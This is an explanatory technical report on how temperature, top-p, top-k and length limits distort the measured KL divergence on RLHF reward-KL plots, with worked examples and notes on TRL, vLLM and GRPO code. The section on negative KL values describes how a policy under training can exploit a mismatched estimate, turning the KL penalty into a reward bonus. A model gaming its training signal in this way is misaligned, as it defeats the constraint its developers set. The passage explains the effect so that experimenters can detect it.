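# How decoding settings and sample size change the measured KL divergence between a tuned language model and its reference

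## What a reward-KL plot shows and how one point is measured

Given a prompt, a language model assigns every token in its vocabulary (a token is a word or a piece of one) a probability of coming next. Software draws one token, appends it to the text, and repeats until the model produces an end marker. The model thus defines a probability distribution over responses to the prompt, called a policy in reinforcement learning.

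After training a language model on large amounts of text, developers often tune it towards responses that people prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses, and developers train a second model on those choices to give any response a score, called the reward. For example, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues asked labelers to pick the best of four continuations of a text, trained a reward model on the picks, and then trained the language model to increase that reward.

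The reward only approximates what people want, and a policy optimized for it without constraint can produce bad text. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists repeated text, switches of language and excessive special characters among the symptoms. So Ziegler and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the reward. The penalty is a coefficient β times the log-ratio, which is the log-probability of the response under the policy minus its log-probability under a reference model, usually the checkpoint from which tuning started. The expected log-ratio over the policy's own responses is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of the policy from the reference.

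A reward-KL plot shows each tuned model as one point, with its KL on the horizontal axis and its mean reward on the vertical axis. The reward-KL frontier is the curve of the highest reward reached at each KL value. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), which introduced a way of tuning on preference data without a separate reward model, explains that both quantities matter because a slightly higher reward at a much higher KL is not necessarily an improvement. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual criterion, which is that one method is preferable to another when its curve dominates, meaning that it earns more reward at the same KL.

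Plotting reward against measured KL also helps compare runs after training, since the coefficient β does not fix how far a model ends up from its reference. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL values, which made the models hard to compare. For some experiments, they added a controller that adjusted β during training to reach a KL target.

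For a known reward function, the plot can also show the highest possible mean reward at each KL. The policy that reaches this maximum gives each response a probability proportional to its probability under the reference model times exp(reward/β). Varying β traces out the best possible curve. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the low-KL part of that curve for a 124-million-parameter model, with a sentiment classifier as the reward, and drew it next to their trained policies. After 2 million training episodes the policies were clearly below the curve, and longer training closed most of the gap.

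An early version of the plot for language models appeared in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained summarizers at a range of KL penalties and plotted human preference against the degree of optimization; the summaries first improved and then got worse. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced the human judges with a large "gold" reward model and found the same rise and fall. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026), Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues plot reward gain against KL for a summarization task and a safety task, along with an estimate of the maximum possible gain. The reinforcement-learning algorithms PPO and GRPO stayed well below that estimate at every KL tested, while best-of-n (drawing n responses and keeping the one with the highest reward) came close.

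How much a better result on a reward-KL plot matters depends on what KL is taken to measure. Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe it as a proxy for how much of the base model's general ability survives. Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare the amount of optimization between different algorithms, because some changes to a policy raise its KL without affecting the reward, and a small, well-targeted change can alter behavior substantially while adding little KL. Two models at equal KL may therefore have changed by different amounts in other respects, though their rewards at that KL can still be compared. The choice of reward also matters. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty raised the score on the reward model used for training, at a given KL, but produced no measurable gain in gold reward, though they think this result could be sensitive to hyperparameters.

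### The KL divergence and its chain rule

Write π(y | x) for the probability that the policy gives to response y after prompt x, and ρ(y | x) for the reference model's probability. For one prompt,

KL(π ‖ ρ) = Σ π(y | x) · log( π(y | x) / ρ(y | x) ),

where the sum runs over every possible response y. The logarithm is the log-ratio, and the weights are the policy's own probabilities. The value on the horizontal axis is the average of this quantity over a set of prompts.

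Suppose that responses are one token long. After "The film was", the policy gives "great", "good", "fine" and "awful" probabilities of 0.50, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10, and the reference model gives them 0.25, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.40. The log-ratios are 0.69, 0, 0.41 and −1.39, and their average under the policy, which is the KL divergence, is 0.27. Although a single log-ratio can be negative, as it is for "awful", the KL is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

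KL divergence is in nats when computed with natural logarithms. One nat corresponds to a factor of e, about 2.72, in probability, and equals about 1.44 bits. Ziegler and colleagues steered their sentiment policy to a KL divergence of 10 nats. At that value, continuations sampled from the policy are, as a geometric mean, about 22,000 times more probable under the policy than under the reference model.

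The chain rule splits this number over token positions. Let hₜ be the history at position t, meaning the prompt and all response tokens before t. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities π(yₜ | hₜ) of its tokens, with the end marker as the last of them. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the log-ratio of a response is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens. Now hold a history fixed and average over the next token alone. The result is the KL between two next-token distributions, and averaging over histories gives

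KL(π ‖ ρ) = expected value, over responses y from π, of Σₜ KL( π(· | hₜ) ‖ ρ(· | hₜ) ).

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, give an equivalent form, which they credit to Malagutti and colleagues. It is a sum over all possible prefixes, each weighted by the policy's probability of reaching it. The prefixes therefore have to come from the policy, and comparing the two models' predictions along human-written text measures a different quantity.

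The sum over positions is the sequence-level KL, which *Direct Preference Optimization* reports. It tends to grow with length. The 10 nats above were for continuations of 24 tokens, or about 0.42 nats per token. At the same rate, a summary of 75 tokens, the limit in the summarization task of Ziegler and colleagues, would come to 31 nats. Per-token KL divides by length, but its value depends on the averaging rule. For two responses, one of 10 tokens with a log-ratio of 5 and one of 100 tokens with a log-ratio of 10, dividing each log-ratio by its response's length and then averaging gives 0.30 nats per token, whereas dividing the total log-ratio by the total number of tokens gives 0.14.

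Reward-KL plots use KL(π ‖ ρ), which is large when the policy puts substantial probability on responses to which the reference model assigns low probability. Reversing the direction changes the value. In the film example, KL(π ‖ ρ) is 0.27 nats and KL(ρ ‖ π) is 0.34. The gap can be much larger. If tuning drove the policy's probability of "awful" to zero, KL(ρ ‖ π) would be infinite while KL(π ‖ ρ) stayed finite. Sources name the two directions inconsistently, so it is safer to check the formula than to rely on the name. Lambert calls KL(π ‖ ρ) the reverse KL, while Monteiro Paes and colleagues at one point call it the forward KL. Lambert also describes work by Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) that relates a model's forgetting of earlier tasks to KL(ρ ‖ π).

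Nobody computes the sequence-level KL exactly. Amini and colleagues point out that it is a sum over infinitely many strings, and that no efficient shortcut should be expected for neural language models. Even with a length limit, there are too many strings to sum over. GPT-2, the model that Ziegler and colleagues tuned, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which gives roughly 7 × 10¹¹² strings of exactly 24 tokens. But the KL is an expected value under the policy, which is easy to sample from, so experimenters estimate it by drawing responses and averaging their log-ratios. This Monte Carlo estimator, often written k1, is right on average, but a small sample can give a negative value, and there are less noisy alternatives.

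### Decoding settings

Decoding settings are the rules for drawing a response from the model's probabilities. The table applies four of them, one at a time, to the policy's distribution from the film example (rounded to two decimals).

| Next token | Unmodified | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 2 | Top-k, k = 2 | Top-p, p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
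| good | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| fine | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.17 |
| awful | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0 | 0 |

Temperature is a number T that divides the logits, the raw scores that determine the model's probabilities. Dividing by T has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities, which sharpens the distribution, and a temperature of 2 takes their square roots, which flattens it. As T approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1. Some experimenters build the temperature into the model. Ziegler and colleagues divided the logits of their pretrained model by 0.7 before tuning on the continuation tasks, so "temperature 1" in the later stages meant 0.7 for the original model.

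Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, sets the probabilities of the rest to zero and rescales those that remain so they sum to 1. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches p. At p = 0.8 that takes three tokens here, because the first two reach only 0.75. If "great" alone had a probability of 0.85, top-p would keep one token, while top-k would still keep two. Applying a temperature of 0.5 first makes the same top-p rule keep two tokens instead of three. The remaining settings are a maximum length, at which generation stops even if the response is incomplete, and a minimum length, before which the software blocks the end marker.

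### The steps behind one frontier point

With a policy checkpoint and a reference model in hand, the measurement goes as follows.

1. Choose the prompts. Their source, number and length are all open. For sentiment tasks, Ziegler and colleagues used book excerpts of 32 to 64 tokens, while Amini and colleagues used the first 2 to 8 tokens of 512 film reviews.

2. Choose the decoding settings: temperature, top-p, top-k and the length limits.

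3. Draw responses from the policy. The choice here is how many to draw for each prompt. One is the cheapest. Amini and colleagues drew 4,000, because they were studying the estimators themselves.

4. Score each response under both models. A forward pass through each model gives a log-probability for every token, and the experimenter adds these up over the response. Prompt tokens and padding stay out of the sum, since the policy did not generate them. The choice is whether to take the log-probabilities from the unmodified models or from the distributions after temperature and truncation.

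5. Average the log-ratios. If a response has a log-probability of −50.2 under the policy and −57.0 under the reference model, it contributes 6.8 nats. The choices are the estimator, the weight of each prompt, and sequence-level or per-token reporting.

6. Average the rewards. The experimenter decides which reward function to use, and whether to compute it on the same responses that gave the KL. The zero point is a convention: Gao and colleagues shift every reward model so that the initial policy scores 0 on average.

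A frontier needs many such points. Rafailov and colleagues made 22 training runs across the methods they compared, mostly varying how strongly each run kept the policy close to the reference model, and measured each policy every 100 training steps. They used the task's true reward, given by a sentiment classifier, and their method achieved higher reward than PPO at every KL.

The choices in steps 2 and 4 must match, although code often makes them in different places. In Lambert's short example program, one function generates the tokens and a later line computes log-probabilities from the unmodified logits of both models. If the generating function runs at temperature 1 without truncation, both steps use the same policy distribution. At any other setting, the responses come from one distribution, the sampled policy, and the policy's log-probabilities come from another, the scored policy. The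 average log-ratio then no longer estimates the KL divergence of either one from the reference model, because the formula requires the responses and the policy's log-probabilities to come from the same distribution.

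## Temperature: which policy the KL value describes

Suppose a paper reports a KL of 12 nats for a model sampled at temperature 0.7. The number could describe the model as trained, the model as run at 0.7, or neither, depending on where the code applied the temperature.

Let π_T and ρ_T be the policy and the reference model at temperature T. The software rescales the distribution at every position, so π_T differs from the distribution obtained by raising the probability of each whole response to the power 1/T. Computing a response's probability under π_T therefore requires the logits.

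### Four quantities with one name

With T = 1 everywhere, the measurement gives KL(π ‖ ρ), which is how far tuning has moved the model's distribution before any decoding settings alter it.

Dividing both models' logits by T, for both sampling and scoring, gives KL(π_T ‖ ρ_T), the divergence between the two models' outputs when both run at temperature T. Ziegler and colleagues report this type of KL for their continuation tasks, with T = 0.7. In those tasks, the reference model is GPT-2 further trained on books, with its logits divided by 0.7, and the policy starts from that rescaled model.

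Rescaling only the policy gives KL(π_T ‖ ρ), which measures how far the tuned model, sampled at temperature T, is from the reference model at temperature 1. It suits comparisons in which temperature is one of the interventions. For example, *Internalize the Temperature* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares two remedies for models that had become too concentrated during reinforcement learning. One is to raise the sampling temperature to 1.2, and the other is to train the model to imitate its own distribution at 1.2. If the reference is the checkpoint before the remedy, raising the temperature leaves KL(π ‖ ρ) at zero because the weights don't change. The model now produces different text, though, and KL(π_T ‖ ρ) measures that difference.

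The last combination samples responses from π_T but takes both log-probabilities from the unmodified models, as Lambert's example program would at any temperature other than 1. The result, which this report calls the mismatched average, is the tuned model's log-probability minus the reference model's, averaged over text sampled at T. It is a valid statistic, but it is not a distance between two distributions.

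### A three-token example

Suppose the policy gives three tokens the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the reference model gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The log-ratios are 0.336, −0.405 and −0.693. Weighting them by the policy's probabilities gives KL(π ‖ ρ) = 0.085 nats.

A temperature of 0.5 squares the policy's probabilities, giving 0.49, 0.04 and 0.01. Dividing by their sum, 0.54, gives π_T = (0.907, 0.074, 0.019). The same steps for the reference model, where the squares sum to 0.38, give ρ_T = (0.658, 0.237, 0.105). Weighting the original log-ratios by π_T instead of π gives the mismatched average, 0.262. The table also gives the other two quantities, as well as the values at a temperature of 2 and the totals for a 50-position response with the same distributions at every position.

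| Quantity | Responses drawn from | Log-ratio | T = 0.5, per token | T = 0.5, 50 positions | T = 2, per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL(π ‖ ρ) | π | log(π/ρ) | 0.085 | 4.3 | 0.085 |
| KL(π_T ‖ ρ_T) | π_T | log(π_T/ρ_T) | 0.173 | 8.7 | 0.025 |
| KL(π_T ‖ ρ) | π_T | log(π_T/ρ) | 0.393 | 19.7 | 0.001 |
| Mismatched average | π_T | log(π/ρ) | 0.262 | 13.1 | −0.074 |

At T = 0.5, the largest value for the same two models is more than four times the smallest. The proportions will vary in real text, partly because temperature also changes which histories the policy generates.

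Lowering the temperature can either raise or lower KL(π_T ‖ ρ_T). In the example, it rises from 0.025 at T = 2 to 0.173 at T = 0.5, then falls to 0.116 at T = 0.25. It approaches zero as T does because both models favor the same token. Where the two models favor different tokens, the KL grows without limit as T approaches zero. A value measured at a very low temperature therefore depends mostly on how often tuning has changed the top token.

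No fixed factor converts one quantity into another. The log-ratio of the rescaled models is 1/T times the original log-ratio, plus a correction that depends on the sums used in rescaling. Here the correction is log(0.38/0.54) = −0.351, which gives 2 × 0.262 − 0.351 = 0.173. In a real response the correction differs at every position, so a reader cannot recover it from the reported average alone.

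### Drawing from one distribution and scoring with another

The mismatched average is a case of a general identity. Let q be the sampled policy, which may be any distribution over responses, and let π and ρ be the two distributions that supply the log-probabilities. For any response that q can produce,

log(π/ρ) = log(q/ρ) − log(q/π),

because log q cancels. Averaging both sides over responses drawn from q turns each term on the right into a KL divergence:

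average log-ratio → KL(q ‖ ρ) − KL(q ‖ π).

The first term is the distance from the sampled policy to the reference model. The second is the distance from the sampled policy to the scored policy, which is zero only when the two policies are the same. In the example at T = 0.5, the terms are 0.393 and 0.131, and their difference is 0.262.

The result is a difference between two divergences, so it is negative whenever the sampled policy is closer to the reference model than to the scored policy. This happens in the T = 2 column, where flattening the policy turns (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) into (0.52, 0.28, 0.20). The flattened policy almost matches the reference model, so its divergence from the reference is nearly zero and smaller than its divergence from the scored policy.

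Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, gives a more extreme case. Let the policy be (0.6, 0.4) and the reference model (0.8, 0.2). The true KL(π ‖ ρ) is 0.105 nats. Greedy decoding always produces the first token, so every response contributes log(0.6/0.8) = −0.288, and the average is −0.288 at any sample size. The identity gives the same value, as 0.223 − 0.511. When sampling and scoring match, a small sample can also make the Monte Carlo estimate negative by chance, but this effect disappears as the sample grows.

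The mismatched average can overestimate or underestimate KL(π ‖ ρ). A low temperature shifts weight towards the policy's most probable tokens. The average is too high if tuning raised the probability of those tokens, as in the three-token example, and too low if tuning lowered the top token's probability but left it the most probable, as in the greedy example.

An experimenter who sees a negative value can tell that something is wrong. The k3 estimator, which adds (ratio minus 1) to each log-ratio, is never negative, so the experimenter can't tell from the sign. In the greedy example it gives 0.046 nats, which is plausible but less than half the true KL.

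On a reward-KL plot, the mistake can make a model look better than is possible. Each of the three genuine divergences has its own curve of maximum reward, calculated from the reference distribution in its formula. The mismatched average has no such limit, so a point plotted with it may land above the curve or to the left of zero. In training, a negative average turns the KL penalty into a bonus.

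For temperatures below 1, the second term, KL(π_T ‖ π), is at most the policy's entropy at each position (the average of −log π over tokens drawn from π). The error per token is therefore small when the policy is nearly certain of every token. Yang, Yu and colleagues applied their remedy to a checkpoint whose mean token entropy was below 0.08 nats. Even with an entropy of only 0.08 nats at every position, the bound for a 1,000-token response would be 80 nats, though the actual error could be much smaller.

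An experimenter who has saved the responses can often correct the measurement. Rescoring the saved responses with the policy at temperature T gives KL(π_T ‖ ρ), and rescoring them with both models at T gives KL(π_T ‖ ρ_T). Estimating KL(π ‖ ρ) requires either drawing new responses at temperature 1 or weighting each saved response by π/π_T. New responses are usually the better choice. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Comedy of Estimators* that weights of this kind, computed over whole responses, have high variance when the responses are long.

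### What common training code does

OpenAI's original code for the experiments of Ziegler and colleagues computes a response's log-probability at the same temperature used to sample it. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), which reproduces that code, describes how it divides the logits by this temperature before computing the log-probability. The code also samples from the whole vocabulary, without top-k or top-p.

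In what they call an informal test, the reproduction team left out the division, and the KL rose faster than expected while performance deteriorated. The error in the three-token example is in the same direction. At T = 0.7, the mismatched average is 0.184 nats per token, while KL(π_T ‖ ρ_T) is 0.136. But the team's test does not separate measurement error from the effect on training. Without the division, the training updates also use probabilities that do not belong to the sampled policy, so the policy itself may have drifted further.

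*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) reproduces the summarization work of Stiennon and colleagues. It samples 53 tokens per response at temperature 0.7 and plots the mean of the summed per-token KL between the tuned policy and the supervised model it was tuned from. That description fits both KL(π_T ‖ ρ_T) and the mismatched average. If every position looked like the three-token example, the two would be 7.2 and 9.7 nats over 53 tokens, a large enough difference to change the order of two methods on a plot.

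Many experimenters use TRL, Hugging Face's library for tuning language models, instead of writing this code themselves. Its PPO trainer has changed over time. In the older version 0.11.4, according to Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* page, the user passes the sampling settings to a `generate` method and then passes the finished responses to a `step` method. Neither `step` nor the documented method for computing log-probabilities takes a temperature, so someone who generated at 0.7 would have logged the mismatched average unless the code rescaled the logits elsewhere. By default, this trainer also adjusted β to steer the KL towards a target of 6, so a wrong KL value would have affected the training too.

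Hugging Face's current *PPO Trainer* page defines the logged `objective/kl` as the mean KL divergence between the current policy and the reference policy. This definition leaves unclear whether the trainer divides both models' logits by the temperature. It probably does, since Hugging Face bases the implementation on *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* and also lists the 2023 post among its references. Anyone who reports `objective/kl` from a run at a temperature other than 1 should still check the source code of the installed version, especially since the trainer is now in the experimental part of the library, where code is more likely to change.

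TRL's trainer for GRPO, the other common reinforcement-learning algorithm, clearly applies the sampling temperature to both models. In the copy of Hugging Face's *grpo_trainer.py* with a 2026 copyright notice, one function runs a model, divides its logits by the temperature and returns the log-probability of each token. The trainer calls this function for both the policy and the reference model, and a comment beside the division cites the 2023 post. As far as temperature is concerned, these are therefore the log-probabilities that KL(π_T ‖ ρ_T) uses, and two runs at different temperatures log different quantities. The function does not apply top-p or top-k, which raise a separate problem covered in the next section. When β is zero, the trainer does not score the reference model, so an experimenter who wants a KL value has to measure it afterwards.

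The sampled and scored policies can also differ when every temperature is 1. For speed, training programs often generate text with a dedicated engine such as vLLM and score it with the training code, and small numerical differences between the two produce slightly different distributions from the same weights. The identity still holds, with q as the engine's distribution, so the average log-ratio falls short of KL(q ‖ ρ) by KL(q ‖ π). According to a comment in Hugging Face's GRPO code, the mismatch with vLLM can be large and can harm training. The trainer logs the mean and maximum absolute difference between the two log-probabilities of each sampled token, but the KL depends on the signed mean, engine minus training code, which estimates KL(q ‖ π) per token. A signed mean of only 0.001 nats would add up to about 4 nats over a response of 4,096 tokens, the maximum length in some of the experiments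 of Shah and colleagues. Taking the policy's log-probabilities from the engine and the reference model's from the training code would give KL(q ‖ ρ), but even an untuned model would then have a small positive KL. Delay also makes the sampled and scored policies differ. In the asynchronous runs that Shah and colleagues study, the responses come from an earlier version of the policy, and none of the ways they examine of including the KL penalty then gives an unbiased gradient.

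### Choosing a temperature and testing for a mismatch

When comparing training methods, temperature 1 is the best default for sampling responses and for scoring them under both models. The KL value then depends on the two models and the prompts, and another group can reproduce it without knowing the intended decoding settings. However, KL(π ‖ ρ) may describe text that users never see. If developers train and run the policy at another temperature, KL(π_T ‖ ρ_T) describes its use better, and a paper can report both values. Shah and colleagues avoid this choice in their main experiments by sampling at temperature 1 in both training and evaluation.

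KL(π_T ‖ ρ) is worth reporting only when temperature is part of what the experiment compares. It should be reported alongside the same measurement for the untuned model, which is also nonzero when T differs from 1. In the three-token example, the KL between the reference model at T = 0.5 and the same model at T = 1 is 0.057 nats per token, or 2.85 nats over 50 positions. In every case, the paper should state the temperatures used to sample responses, score the policy, score the reference model and obtain the reward values, since the last may differ from the others.

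A simple test of the code is to run the whole measurement with the reference model in place of the policy. Every log-ratio should then be zero, apart from numerical error. If the code rescales only one of the two models, it returns the 0.057 nats per token from the previous paragraph instead. The same test catches a wrong checkpoint or tokens misaligned between the two models.

However, scoring a model against itself cannot detect the mismatched average. Both log-probabilities come from the same unmodified model, so their difference is zero at any sampling temperature. Detecting the error requires comparing the sampler with the scorer. The most direct way is to record the log-probability that the generating software assigned to each sampled token, subtract the scoring code's log-probability for that token, and average the differences. This average estimates KL(q ‖ π) per token and should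 be zero within sampling error if the sampler and scorer use the same distribution. In the three-token example, it would be 0.131 at T = 0.5. The recorded log-probabilities must be computed after the temperature rescaling, because those from before it would match the scorer's at any temperature and the test would miss the error.

If the generating software does not store log-probabilities, entropy can be used to check whether the responses came from the scored policy. If they did, the average of −log π over the drawn tokens equals the average entropy of π over the same positions, within sampling error. An average below the entropy means that the sampler is sharper than the scored policy, and an average above it means that the sampler is flatter. In the three-token example, the policy's entropy is 0.802 nats, but tokens drawn at T = 0.5 have an average −log π of 0.486. The scoring pass already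 produces the full distribution at every position, and the function in Hugging Face's GRPO code can return both quantities. The two entropies that Hugging Face's current PPO trainer logs are unsuitable for this check, because the trainer sums one over the response and measures the other while the policy is changing.

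## Top-p, top-k and length limits

Sampling and scoring can use different distributions even when both use the correct temperature. Top-p and top-k remove tokens, and a minimum length blocks the end marker, but scoring code often omits all three rules. The resulting error is easier to calculate than a temperature error because it depends on a single number at each position, the total probability the model originally gave the allowed tokens.

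### The kept mass

Let S be the set of tokens that top-p or top-k keeps at some position, and let Z, the kept mass, be the total probability that the policy π gives them. *A Non-monotonic Self-terminating Language Model* (2022) writes out the distribution that the sampler then uses: every token in S has probability π/Z, and every other token has probability zero. Call this truncated policy q. Only tokens in S contribute to its divergence from π, and they all have the same log-ratio:

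KL(q ‖ π) = Σ q · log( (π/Z) / π ) = Σ q · log(1/Z) = −log Z.

The last step works because q sums to 1. By the chain rule, the divergence over a whole response is the sum of −log Z over its positions, averaged over responses drawn from q.

Suppose the policy gives three tokens the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the reference model gives them 0.5, 0.05 and 0.45, and the sampler uses top-p with p = 0.85. The first token's probability is below 0.85, so the sampler also keeps the second, and their total probability Z is 0.9. The truncated policy is (0.667, 0.333, 0), and its KL divergence from the untruncated policy is −log 0.9 = 0.105 nats.

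Sampling responses from the truncated policy q but taking both log-probabilities from the unmodified models gives the mismatched average described in the previous section. This average is lower than KL(q ‖ ρ) by the expected sum of −log Z. In the example, the mismatched average is 0.719 nats, KL(q ‖ ρ) is 0.824, and KL(π ‖ ρ), the divergence for the untruncated policy, is 0.497. The average therefore underestimates the divergence for the truncated policy and overestimates it for the untruncated policy. With other probabilities, it can underestimate both.

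### How large the error is

Top-p guarantees that Z is at least p, so the error is at most −log p per token. For p = 0.9, this limit is 0.105 nats per token, or 10.5 nats over 100 tokens. Even a mild setting such as p = 0.99 can matter in long responses, because its limit of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 30 nats over 3,000 tokens. The guarantee holds only if the kept set comes from the current policy. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) uses a training method that takes the set from a copy of the policy updated only at intervals, so Z can fall below p between updates.

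The real error is usually smaller than the limit because top-p keeps whole tokens, and their total probability usually exceeds p. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), which introduced top-p, describes peaked distributions, in which a few tokens hold most of the probability. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) reports that GPT-2 assigns "is" a probability of 0.96 after "My name". Top-p at 0.9 would keep only that token, for an error of 0.041 nats, less than half the limit. But this is one position after one prompt, so it is weak evidence about the average over a response. Z exceeds p by less than the probability of the last token kept, which is small where the model is uncertain, so the error there is close to the limit.

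The average therefore depends on how many positions are uncertain. According to Hugging Face's TRL *Paper Index*, high-entropy tokens are a minority in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, a study of reasoning models. If Z were 0.9 at 20 of 100 positions and almost 1 at the others, the error would be 2.1 nats, compared with 10.5 if Z were 0.9 at all 100.

Top-k gives no such guarantee, because the probability it keeps depends on the distribution. *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation* (2026) explains that k tokens hold only k/|V| of the probability if the distribution is uniform over a vocabulary of size |V|, while a single token may hold 99% if the distribution is skewed. For k = 50 and GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, −log Z is at most 6.9 nats per token, and it is far smaller when the policy puts most of its probability on a few tokens. Under any rule that keeps the most probable token,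 −log Z cannot exceed the policy's entropy at that position, which is the same bound as for temperatures below 1.

The comparison of sampler and scorer from the previous section also measures this error, because log q minus log π equals −log Z for every sampled token. But the generating software has to supply log q. By default, vLLM returns log-probabilities from the model's raw output, before temperature or any other adjustment, according to its *v1 guide*. vLLM's developers changed its `processed_logprobs` mode to include temperature, top-k and top-p because reinforcement-learning workflows may need the final values. The training library Swift logs an estimate of the KL between the generating policy and the training policy, according to its *training inference mismatch* page. That estimate can include the truncation error only if the recorded log-probabilities are computed after truncation.

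When temperature and top-p are both used, Z also depends on their order. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) says that temperature is typically applied first, then top-p. In *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026), top-p selects a set of tokens using the model's own probabilities, and temperature then reshapes the distribution within that set. For the film example's policy at T = 0.5 and p = 0.8, "great" has a probability of 0.80 under the first order and 0.75 under the second. If a paper reports only the two settings, readers can't tell which order was used.

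### Truncating both models can make the KL infinite

Applying the same decoding setting to both models before scoring fixes the problem for temperature, but generally not for truncation such as top-p, because each model keeps its own set of tokens.

In the three-token example, the policy keeps the first and second tokens. The reference model keeps its two most probable tokens, the first and third, which have a total probability of 0.95, and gives the second token probability zero. The truncated policy produces the second token a third of the time, so that token's log-ratio is log(0.333/0), which is infinite, and so is the KL. Without truncation, the KL between the same two models is 0.497 nats.

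If the tuned model can generate even one token that the truncated reference model excludes at that position, the sequence-level KL is infinite, however rarely the token occurs. A small sample may miss such tokens. If 1% of responses contain one, about 60% of samples of 50 responses will contain none, and the estimate will look normal.

When such a token appears, the code should return infinity. Programmers often prevent this because an infinite value would spoil a training update or a plot, but the number that replaces infinity depends on the method they use. The table shows the result for the three-token example in a large sample.

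| Treatment of the second token | Reported value, nats per token |
|---|---|
| None (correct) | infinite |
| Leave its draws out of the average | 0.236 |
| Count its log-ratio as zero | 0.158 |
| Raise the reference probability to 10⁻⁸ | 5.9 |
| Set the reference log-probability to −9,999 | 3,333 |
| Apply the policy's kept set to both models | 0.226 |

vLLM's response format sets the log-probability field to −9,999 by default. A KL in the thousands is a reason to check for a value like this, but smaller values of this kind would go unnoticed.

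The last row is a genuine KL between two distributions, and it is finite as long as the reference model gives every token some probability. Sharing a kept set is useful in training. *(모델 요약) DeepSeek-V3.2*, a summary of DeepSeek's report on that model, lists a "Keep Sampling Mask" that aligns the tokens available under top-p and top-k. But this KL has a serious flaw as a horizontal axis, because the reference distribution changes with the policy. If tuning makes the policy so certain of one token that top-p keeps nothing else, both distributions put probability 1 on that token and the KL is zero, even if the reference model originally gave it a probability of 0.01.

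To save memory, some implementations sample without truncation but sum the KL at each position over only the k most probable tokens. In the example, the first two tokens contribute 0.647 nats, and omitting the third, which contributes −0.150, makes the result too high. In *EMA Policy Gradient*, Zhang and Ba (2026) remove this bias for any k by drawing one token from outside the k and adding its log-ratio, weighted by its probability under the policy divided by the probability of drawing it. The extra draw adds noise, and in a synthetic test the plain truncated sum had lower gradient error until the sample was large enough. Zhang and Ba suggest adding the extra token when k is small and considering the plain sum when k is large.

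### How training can exploit a negative value

Hugging Face's *Training FAQ* for TRL (2024 copy) warns that the measured KL can become negative when the software does not sample purely from the model. The KL penalty then becomes a bonus, and the FAQ says exploiting such a bug is often much easier than learning the intended reward.

Top-k sampling is one cause of negative KL estimates. The policy can flatten its distribution, which lowers the probabilities of the top k tokens, but the sampler still selects only those tokens. Suppose the reference model spreads nearly all its probability evenly over 50 tokens, while the policy spreads a total of 0.1 evenly over the same 50 and scatters the rest over thousands of less probable tokens. With k = 50, the sampled text is almost the same as the reference model's, but every token has a log-ratio of about log 0.1, or −2.3 nats. If training penalizes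 the KL estimate, these negative values become a reward bonus. Top-p sampling limits the bonus to −log p per token, whereas under top-k only the vocabulary size limits it.

The second cause is a minimum length. Blocking the end marker until the response reaches that length amounts to truncation with Z equal to 1 minus the end marker's probability. Training can push that probability towards 1 and therefore Z towards zero. Suppose the reference model gives the end marker a probability of 0.01 at every position, the policy gives it 0.99, and the two models agree on the relative probabilities of all other tokens. With a minimum of 20 tokens, the first 20 tokens are distributed exactly as under the reference model with the same block, but each has a log-ratio of log(0.01/0.99) = −4.6 nats, for a total of −92. At β = 0.1, this total adds a bonus of 9.2 to the policy's reward.

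The 2024 copy of the FAQ reverses the direction of this effect. It describes a very low probability on the end marker and high probabilities on all other tokens, which would make the other tokens' log-ratios slightly positive. A thread on Hugging Face's forum, *Negative KL-divergence RLHF implementation*, quotes a different wording of the passage, which correctly puts the high probability on the end marker.

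For PPO training, the FAQ recommends these settings:

- a minimum length of −1, which leaves the end marker available;
- `top_k` at 0 and `top_p` at 1.0, which turn truncation off;
- random sampling instead of greedy decoding;
- the end marker as the padding token, since most decoder models lack a separate one;
- an explicit maximum number of new tokens, 32 in the example.

The list doesn't include temperature, so an experimenter should set that explicitly too. If KL turns negative under other settings, Hugging Face suggests returning to the listed settings and checking whether the problem persists. TRL once printed a similar warning during training, which gave incorrect generation settings as a possible cause. In the forum thread *Unstable PPO training*, a user reports this warning at a KL of −5,529.82. The user's log also shows an average probability ratio above 10¹⁵ between successive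 policies, so the settings may not have been the main cause.

Hugging Face's documentation index, *TRL*, still lists a training FAQ, and the reasoning behind the 2024 advice does not depend on the library version. Other current documentation is partly consistent with that advice. Unsloth's *Advanced Reinforcement Learning Documentation* sets temperature and top-p to 1.0 by default and turns top-k off. But one recipe in Hugging Face's *Paper Index* trains with a top-p of 0.99 and a top-k of 100. That recipe also sets β to zero, so the reward contains no KL term to exploit. Reasoning models have often been trained without the KL penalty, according to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*.

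### Maximum length

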